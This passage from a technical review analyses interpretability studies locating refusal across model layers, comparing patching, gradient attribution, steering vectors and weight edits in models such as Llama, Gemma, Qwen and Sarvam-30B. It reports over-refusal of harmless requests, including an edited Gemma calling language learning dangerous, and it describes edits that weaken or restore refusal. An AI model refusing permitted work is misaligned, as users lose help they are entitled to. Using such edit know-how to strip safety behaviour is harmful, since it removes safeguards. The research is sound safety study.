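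| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 43.2 → 35.2 | 43.2 → 39.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning SFT | 36.0 → 17.2 | 38.0 → 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 32.8 → 5.6 | 31.2 → 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 16.4 → 7.6 | 18.8 → 8.4 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers used direction length to choose layers 27 to 31 after SFT and layers 22 to 26 after reasoning SFT. In the second case, the direction was longest at layers 24 to 26, 36 and 37, but they avoided 36 and 37 because those were among the layers with large patching effects. Both chosen groups come earlier than most of the layers that patching selected, yet steering there had a larger effect. This suggests that a patching peak is a poor guide to where to steer, even when patching and steering both concern refusal in the same model.

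Qwen3-8B with ORPO is an exception to the paper's conclusion that steering is consistently more effective at the layers where the direction is longest. Steering those layers reduced harmful answers by 8.8 points, compared with 10.4 points for the layers chosen by patching. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 49.5% to 34.0%, while steering the layers chosen by patching barely changed it. In the SFT version of Qwen3-8B, steering the longest-direction layers produced a much larger gain in refusal, but MMLU accuracy fell from 59.0% to 30.0%.

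The comparison may also have favoured the layers with the longest steering directions, because multiplying every layer's direction by the same number pushes hardest where the direction is longest. If every direction were rescaled to the same length, the push would still turn the shorter residual streams of lower layers more than the longer ones near the output. The results are also noisy. Steering at zero strength should change nothing, but in the ORPO version of Qwen3-8B, MMLU accuracy at zero strength was 49.5% with one group of layers and 57.0% with the other.

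### A gradient profile with two peaks

Kasliwal and colleagues got a very different profile with EAP-IG. They scored individual output channels of the MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a channel is one entry of the vector that an MLP adds to the stream. They excluded the first layer, which left 126,976 channels, 4,096 in each of 31 layers. For each of five categories of harmful request (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual), they kept the highest-scoring 20% of channels.

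The selected channels were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31, the last layer (numbering starts at 0), with few in the middle of the model. Kasliwal and colleagues interpret this to mean that refusal is computed in two places, where early layers form a representation of the request and the last layer finalizes the reply.

The scores can't fully support that interpretation. The two runs being compared contain the same harmful request and differ only in the opening of the response that follows it. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so every activation within the request is identical in both runs. EAP-IG multiplies the difference in activations by a gradient, so the score at those positions is exactly zero, and the whole score comes from the tokens of the added opening. The early layers may therefore score highly because they process different words,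 such as "I cannot" and "Sure, here is", rather than because they detect harm in the request.

The peak at the final layer could also be less specific to refusal than it looks, because the target was a divergence, which counts every difference in how the sentences continue. Comparing two openings unrelated to refusal would show whether the same two peaks appear.

For each pair of categories, the channels selected for both made up 54% to 61% of those selected for either, with an average of 57%. Two random selections from all the eligible channels would overlap by about 11%. The paper concludes that the categories share much of the same refusal circuit. But if the channels for each category were chosen at random from the same eight or nine layers, the expected overlap would also be close to 57%. Most of the overlap could therefore come from selecting channels in the same layers, even if the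 categories don't rely on the same channels.

### Strengthening refusal with the selected weights

The strongest evidence for the scores comes from using them to edit a model. Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights behind the selected channels, less than 5% of the model's parameters, to get a weight change that favours refusal. They scaled this change and added it to the original model, choosing the scale separately for each model and category. They aimed to keep refusals of harmless prompts below 10%, or 15% for health and legal requests.

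They ran two useful comparisons. One applied the same procedure to the lowest-scoring channels, with the same strength and training data. The other edited all the MLP output weights without using the scores. The table averages the results over the five categories:

| Weights edited | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmless refused |
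|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Highest-scoring channels | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Lowest-scoring channels | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| All MLP outputs | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the highest-scoring channels produced about 20 points more refusal than editing the lowest-scoring ones. This supports the scores, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference because the researchers had tuned the edit strength for the highest-scoring channels. The edit to the lowest-scoring channels caused almost no extra over-refusal, so it could have been made stronger. In Gemma-3-4B, the gap was less than 4 points. Fine-tuning almost any group of MLP output channels in that model can apparently increase refusal.

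In Llama-3.1-8B, editing all the MLP outputs increased refusal of harmful requests as much as editing only the selected channels. The paper emphasises that selection reduced over-refusal, and for crime it fell from 15.4% to 2.6%. But across the other four categories, over-refusal averaged 6.5% without selection and 6.3% with it, and for sexual content selection raised it from 3.8% to 7.2%.

The edited models kept most of their abilities. In the two models above, MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K accuracy within 2.5 points. The largest loss was on IFEval, which tests instruction following, where the edit for sexual content lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 73.9% to 65.4%. Across all six models tested, the edited models refused 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful prompts and 0.6% to 15.8% of harmless ones, so a few edits exceeded the intended limits. These results come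 from single runs, and the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. Eswar and colleagues found that over-refusal can look low on matched prompts like these and still be severe on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The edits also affected requests outside their target category. On a separate set of harmful requests, the Llama-3.1-8B model edited for health refused 96.7% of crime prompts, up from 88.3% before editing. A shared refusal mechanism could explain this, but so could a general increase in the probability of stock refusal openings, which the fine-tuning taught.

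None of these comparisons isolates the effect of depth. The highest- and lowest-scoring channels differ in which layers they come from, but also in which channels they include within each layer. A better test would keep the number of edited channels in each layer the same and pick the channels at random. Editing only layers 1 to 6, or only layer 31, would show whether both peaks contribute.

### How often the peak is late

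The table brings together the profiles of refusal by depth. It includes Eswar and colleagues' rankings of weight rows by integrated gradients and LRP.

| Study | Model | Layers | Measure | Token position | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Probe | Last in prompt | Layer 22 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Probe | Last in prompt | Layer 25 |
| García-Ferrero and colleagues | Qwen3-Next-80B | 48 | Correlation | Last in prompt | Layer 42 |
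| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Whole-stream patching | Not specified | Late with all three training methods |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Whole-stream patching | Not specified | Late with all three training methods |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36 | Whole-stream patching | Not specified | Late with all three training methods |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | EAP-IG on MLP outputs | Last in added opening | Layers 1–6 and 31 |
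| Eswar and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | Integrated gradients on weight rows | Last in prompt | 40% of top rows in early layers (hate) |
| Eswar and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | LRP on weight rows | Last in prompt | 44% of top rows in late layers (hate) |

Refusal scores peak in late layers in all three profiles based on probes or correlations, and in all nine models that Nguyen and colleagues patched. These twelve results don't establish that late layers compute refusal, because the information readable in late layers may have come from lower ones, and whole-stream patching scores tend to peak late for any behaviour.

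The gradient-based results are mixed. EAP-IG gave higher scores to the early and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and integrated gradients gave higher scores to early layers on hate prompts, but a gradient score in Sarvam-30B peaked in the late layers. These results cover only two models, which is too few to establish a general pattern, especially when the targets and scoring units differ.

Some of the variation must come from the scoring method itself, since Eswar and colleagues' two rankings used the same model, prompts and target.

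## Do edits to late layers change refusal most?

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, scored the layers of Sarvam-30B with gradients and intervened at several of them. The gradient score pointed almost entirely to the last layer, but steering in the first half of the model restored the most refusals. One edit to the last layer also worked and did little damage, so late layers can't be ruled out.

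### The scores in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, with 19 layers numbered 0 to 18. It often answers harmful requests in an Indian language that it refuses in English, and Kompella and Mahajan wanted to know where an edit could close that gap. They used harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English and five Indian languages.

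Each layer's attention part and expert block (the mixture of experts) received a gradient × activation score for a refusal token's logit, averaged over requests that the model refused. In layer 18, the last layer, the expert block scored +9.5 and the attention part scored −8.9. All other parts scored close to zero. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the expert block in layer 18 produces the refusal and the attention part suppresses it.

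Direct logit attribution gave more scattered results. The expert blocks in layers 14 to 16 pushed towards refusal, and the one in layer 17 pushed against it (−3.0). In layer 18, the expert block scored +2.5 and the attention part −2.0. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the two methods agree, which is true of the signs in layer 18. But the largest negative term in direct logit attribution, layer 17's expert block, is close to zero in the gradient score.

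The two scores for the last expert block are also hard to reconcile. No later layer processes that block's output, so its direct and total effects should be the same, yet one method gives 2.5 and the other 9.5. The methods may have treated the final normalisation differently or used targets on different scales.

Normalisation may also help explain why the scores of +9.5 and −8.9 nearly cancel, though Kompella and Mahajan don't discuss this. If the gradient passed through the final normalisation, then by the zero-sum identity everything written before the last expert block must score −9.5 in total at that block's input. The attention part accounts for −8.9 of this, which leaves −0.6 for the embedding and the 18 layers below. The identity doesn't determine which component gets the negative score, but a component that writes a very long vector would get most of it whatever the target token,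 as with block 1 in the two-block example. Scoring a few unrelated tokens would show whether they produce the same pair of large scores.

### Steering below the last layer

Kompella and Mahajan steered the model with a harm direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.90. The model therefore seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all six languages, even when it answers the harmful ones.

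The harm direction was almost at right angles to the direction that separates refusing replies from complying ones at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. The length of the difference vector between refusing and complying replies grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan take this growth as evidence that the model writes refusals in its late layers. Some of it probably reflects the growing length of the residual stream, which they describe as unusually long at layer 18.

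Their first steering test added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single forward pass. They then used the logit lens to read the log-probability of a refusal token at several layers:

| Layer | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

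The effect of steering had disappeared by the output. Steering several layers in the same pass made it last only one or two layers longer. The table shows that nearly all of the effect remains at layer 12 and most of the loss comes later, although Kompella and Mahajan describe it as fading within about two layers.

This test is less conclusive than it looks because it measures only the probability that "Sorry" comes next. A log-probability of −38 is a probability below 10⁻¹⁶, so the token had no realistic chance of coming next with or without steering, which is unsurprising in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Steering could still have changed what the model reasoned about and how it eventually replied.

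The second test applied the same vector at every token as the model generated full responses. The prompts were harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had previously answered. Steering at layer 10 made the model clearly refuse 65% of them (95% confidence interval: 50% to 78%), and made it newly refuse only 4% of harmless requests. A random vector of the same length restored refusal in about 13% of the harmful cases, so most of the effect came from the vector's direction rather than from disturbing the model.

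Steering at the same strength restored 87% of refusals at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. It therefore worked best far below the layer with almost all of the gradient score.

The order of the top three layers is unreliable. Layer 10 restored 65% in the main test and 80% in the sweep at the same strength. The paper doesn't give the sweep's sample size, but the first four percentages match 13, 14, 12 and 7 requests out of 15. If the sample size is 15, layers 5 and 8 differ by one request. The fall from 80% to 29% is harder to attribute to chance.

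The sweep may exaggerate the fall for two reasons. First, it used the same multiplier at every layer, so unless the harm vectors grew in proportion to the residual stream, adding them changed the stream's direction less at layer 14 than at layer 5. Second, it used the harm direction at every layer, which is the wrong direction to add at later layers if they represent refusal along a different one. Kompella and Mahajan did try steering with the refusal direction, but it worked in at most one of five cases.

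### Editing the last layer

They also tried to restore refusal by changing layer 18 itself:

| Edit at layer 18 | Answered requests now refused | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output × 0.5 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention output × 0.25 | 37% | 1.92 |
| Expert block output × 2 | 50% (degraded text) | 2.16 |
| Shared expert output × 3 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Restricted edit to eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
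| Removal of four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output was the best of these edits. It restored more than half of the missing refusals, raised perplexity by only 9%, and made the model refuse just one of 35 harmless requests. Someone who followed the rule "steer in the middle" to strengthen refusal would have missed it.

The gradient scores correctly predicted that weakening attention would increase refusal, but they were a poor guide to which edit to make. By a first-order estimate, doubling the expert block should raise the refusal logit by 9.5, and halving the attention output should raise it by about 4.5. But doubling the expert block damaged the text. Its 50% refusal rate comes from a test with only six prompts, and Kompella and Mahajan don't count the outputs as clean refusals. The estimate also predicts that cutting the attention output to a quarter should restore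 more refusals than halving it, but the larger cut restored fewer and nearly doubled perplexity.

Tripling the output of the shared expert, the one expert in the block that runs on every token, made the model repeat the marker that ends its reasoning. Editing individual heads had no measurable effect beyond the 3% of requests that the original model refused on a repeat run. But most of those replies hit the length limit before the model committed to refusing or answering, so the test may have missed some effects.

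These figures don't show whether early steering or late editing is better. The 54% for attention and the 65% for steering at layer 10 come from different sets of prompts, and Kompella and Mahajan didn't measure perplexity under steering. Their table also has no test of halving attention at other layers, so layer 18 might be special, or weakening attention almost anywhere in the upper half might have a similar effect. A language model judged most of the replies. It agreed with a text-matching program in 38 of 39 sampled cases, but there was no large human check of its judgments.

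Late edits also call for care because an edit to particular late experts that works in English may do little in Tamil. At each layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly correlated with harm. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian language's list at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18.

### A partial replication

Kompella and Mahajan repeated parts of the study in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers. It has a similar gap between languages, answering 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. Gradient × activation again gave a large positive score to the last expert block (+10.2 at layer 47) and a large negative score to an attention part, this time at layer 40 (−10.2).

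The final normalisation would produce the exact match between components seven layers apart if the attention part at layer 40 supplied most of the stream's length from there on. The replication therefore shows that the scores have a similar pattern in both models, but it can't show that the pattern is specific to refusal.

The edits transferred less well. Weakening the opposing attention part left perplexity unchanged, but the paper gives no figure for how many refusals it restored. Amplifying expert blocks across a band of layers raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points, to 59%. Stronger amplification brought no further gain and eventually broke the model.

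The paper attributes the difference to architecture, arguing that Sarvam-30B's shared expert can shift the model towards refusal with little damage. But in its own table, tripling the shared expert restored no refusals and multiplied perplexity by nearly 24. Qwen3-30B-A3B also ran without written reasoning, so the replication didn't test the claim that refusal depends on steering throughout generation.

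### Deciding to refuse and writing the refusal

The simplest explanation for these results is that earlier layers can determine whether the model refuses, and a late layer then converts that result into words. A gradient score computed at the end of the prompt can be highest at the late layer, even if editing the earlier layers would change refusal more.

Suppose the margin between refusing and answering is −1 plus half of a harm signal. A middle layer writes the signal, the last expert block reads it and adds half of it to the margin, and the last attention part supplies the −1. The table compares three edits on three requests:

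| Request | Harm signal | Margin before editing | Expert block doubled | Signal raised by 2 | Attention halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, answered | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Harmless, answered | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The expert block adds 2 to the margin on the refused request, so a score averaged over refused requests makes the block look important. Doubling the block hardly helps on the harmful request that the model answers, because the block has almost no signal to amplify there. Raising the signal earlier makes the model refuse that request and still answer the harmless one.

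Halving attention raises every margin by 0.5. That changes no answers in this example, but it would change the answer to a harmful request that was already close to the boundary. This would explain how a late edit can be effective with few side effects. If the model's earlier layers have already detected the harm and something in the late layers narrowly prevents a refusal, weakening it is enough. The same edit would also push borderline harmless requests towards refusal, so a test on 35 easy ones may underestimate how many harmless requests the edited model would refuse.

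The example also points to a mismatch in the Sarvam-30B study, where the scores come from requests that the model refused but the edits are for requests that it answered. Scoring the answered requests separately would show whether the last expert block has anything to amplify for those requests.

### How a steering vector reaches the output

Cheng and colleagues traced how later layers carry a refusal steering vector to the output. They steered at layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

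An attention head's weights set how much it reads from each position, and its values determine what it copies from there. To find out which of these matters, Cheng and colleagues ran the model with and without steering at every generated token. In the steered run, they replaced either the attention weights or the values with those from the unsteered run. They also tried removing only the part of the steering vector that enters the values or the MLPs directly. The table shows how often steering towards refusal made each model refuse harmless requests:

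| Held at its unsteered value, or removed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention weights | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the attention weights reduced the effect of steering by an average of 8.83% across all the tests, compared with 64% for freezing the values. Steering mostly changes what attention heads copy and has little effect on which positions they attend to.

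This follows partly from adding the same vector $s$ at every position. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns what the head reads into its output. Leaving out normalisation,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W(h_j + s) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W h_j + W s$$

because the weights sum to 1. The head adds $Ws$ to the stream wherever it looks. Each head above the steering layer has its own $W$, so each turns the same vector into a different contribution.

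Some of those contributions can be read as words. When Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to $Ws$ for a head at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, the top words were related to prohibition, even for a steering vector that produced only nonsense when they read it directly. The later heads seem to turn a general signal for refusal into something closer to words, as one would expect if refusal is determined and put into words at different layers.

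A vector added near the top layer has few attention heads after it to turn it into a refusal, so it has to raise the probability of refusal words almost directly. Fact edits at the last layer are similarly limited because no attention follows to carry them. This may also explain why repeated steering worked in Sarvam-30B when a single pass didn't. Each steered token leaves a changed activation that later tokens can attend to, so the effect can build up as the reply grows.

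Cheng and colleagues tested only one layer in each model, and their selection rule excluded the last fifth of the layers, so their choice of middle layers is not evidence that late layers work worse. The same is true of other studies that chose middle layers. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from intermediate layers. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports that editing two central layers of a 28-layer model is enough, but its search was anchored at layer 18 on the assumption that the output is already settled in the last layers. C-Δθ edited early layers and the last layer together, so its results can't separate their effects.

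However, Billa found that steering generally had a larger effect on refusal at later layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers.

### Late layers and the wording of a refusal

If late layers produce refusals, changing them should affect how a model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found signs of this in the 42-layer model Gemma-2-9B-it. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the features most associated with harmful requests at layers 9, 20 and 31. The top features at layer 9 concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concerned the language of refusal, such as apologies and safety warnings.

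Suppressing harm-related features at layers 20 and 31 weakened refusal, but suppressing them at layer 9 had almost no effect. At layer 31, the edit also changed the wording of the remaining refusals from first-person statements ("I cannot provide instructions") to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. It also affected responses to requests for the model's hidden instructions, which don't involve dangerous content, as one would expect if layer 31 handles refusal language in general.

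Edits outside the late layers can also change a refusal's wording. Khindkar and Povarova's main experiment added a harm direction at layer 20 while Gemma responded to requests for its hidden instructions. Gemma normally declines these requests by talking about itself as a language model. With the added direction, it still declined but said that the information could harm people. Words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions gave at most 2.16. The word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise may reflect more formulaic refusals.

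Editing layer 20 could also produce refusals where there had been none. Setting 250 harm-related features to the levels they reach on harmful requests made Gemma refuse eight of 50 harmless questions, compared with none in 150 trials with random features. When asked how to learn Spanish, it replied that learning a language was potentially dangerous. The edit changed how the model assessed the request as well as its vocabulary.

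Steering at later layers made the text incoherent more easily. At layer 20, the text stayed coherent at every strength tested, up to 2.0. At layers 25, 28 and 31, it became incoherent at lower strengths, and at layer 31 a strength of 1.5 made every reply incoherent. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, which has 26 layers, the text withstood stronger steering at layer 12 than at layers 16, 18 or 20.

A later layer may need less steering strength. At the lowest strength in the smaller model, steering at layer 16 raised the rate of harm-related words to 4.29 per 100 tokens, compared with 2.79 at layer 12. Khindkar and Povarova tested only ten prompts at each setting, so this difference could be noise. Their feature comparison covers three of 42 layers, with 20 prompts of each type. It supports the idea that layer 31 has more to do with phrasing, but it doesn't show where the decision ends and the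 phrasing begins.

### Reducing over-refusal in Llama

Work on over-refusal is also relevant to late layers, because its goal is to change a mistaken decision to refuse. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a violent sentence or labelling its sentiment. The model refused 55% of these tasks before steering.

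| Steering method | Over-refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One general refusal direction, taken from layer 11 | 25% |
| Layer 30 alone | 17.55% |
| Several middle and late layers, with a vector for each task | 0% |

Layer 30 did better than the general direction, and this seems to favour late layers. But the methods differ in both what they add and where they add it, so the effect of depth can't be isolated from the table. The percentages may also come from different tests. Those for the general direction and the task-specific vectors are multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of 20 prompts, but 17.55% would not.

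The general direction and the task-specific vectors also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, which is a serious side effect. Maskey and colleagues don't report how often the model refused harmful requests after the layer 30 edit, so that edit's lower over-refusal rate doesn't show that it is better.

Their analysis of the activations suggests why the vector matters so much. By layer 12, the activations were grouped mainly by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Mistaken refusals lay close to correct answers for the same task, not in a separate region. The best single direction captured only 47% of the over-refusal directions for different tasks, compared with 80% for refusals of harmful requests. The contrast was much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B (75% and 79%) and Gemma-3-4B (67% and 74%), so a general direction might do better in those models.

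Maskey and colleagues also looked for individual attention heads that cause over-refusal by replacing one head's output at the last position with its output on a prompt that the model answered. The three most effective heads, two in layer 29 and one in layer 30, each changed a refusal into an answer in three of 49 cases. The other two heads in the top five were in layers 25 and 27. These effects cluster in late layers, but no single head comes close to controlling whether the model refuses. Steering layer 30 worked far better, presumably because it shifts the whole residual stream at that point, including the results of earlier layers.

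### An honesty edit that works early

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concerns lying rather than refusal, but it gives a cleaner comparison of depths because the researchers applied the same weight changes to different ranges of layers. Their method uses no gradients and is meant to make models answer truthfully even when a user orders them to lie. They asked each model the same 25 questions with instructions to answer falsely and with instructions to answer truthfully, and compared how active each input to every weight matrix was. They then selected 4% of the weights in each matrix, favouring large weights whose inputs were much more active under orders to lie, and weakened, removed or reversed them.

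On one benchmark, the edit raised the share of honest answers from 31.0% to 87.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.4% to 90.8% in Phi-4-mini. Both models have 32 layers, and editing a single middle layer produced a large part of the gain. Editing only layer 13 of Llama produced 46% of the gain on that benchmark and 51% on a second one, while editing only layer 12 of Phi produced 39% and 36%.

Editing ranges of layers showed the same pattern. In Llama, Phi and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), editing roughly the first half of the model recovered 95% of the gain from editing every layer. Starting from the last layer and working backward, the edit had to cover at least 19 layers to do as well. In Phi, editing only the first 26 layers gave 123% of the full gain on the first benchmark, so also editing the last six reduced the gain.

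The selected weights weren't always in the layers where edits changed refusal most. In Llama and Phi, the weights with positive scores clustered around the layers where a single-layer edit worked best. In three other models, they were spread across the layers or concentrated in later ones, but editing the first half of the layers still produced the effect. Choosing the layer with the most high-scoring weights would have worked in Llama and Phi but could have failed in the other three.

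The timing of the refusal decision may explain this pattern. Selecting weights by their activity while the model generated its answer gave at most a fifth of the gain from selecting them while it processed the instruction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that an edit before the decision changes what later layers receive, while a later edit has to undo the decision.

The edit had side effects that didn't show up in perplexity. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by 8.4 percentage points. Four models also became 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as those in fiction. An early edit can therefore change a decision effectively but do so in too many situations.

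The best depth also depends on the behaviour. CreativityNeuro, an earlier weight edit that makes a model's answers more varied, had most of its effect in later layers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest this is because variety depends on which of many acceptable continuations the model picks, and layers near the output can shape that choice directly. CreativityNeuro also selects weights by a different rule, and they haven't repeated the layer test with that rule, so it could explain some of the difference.
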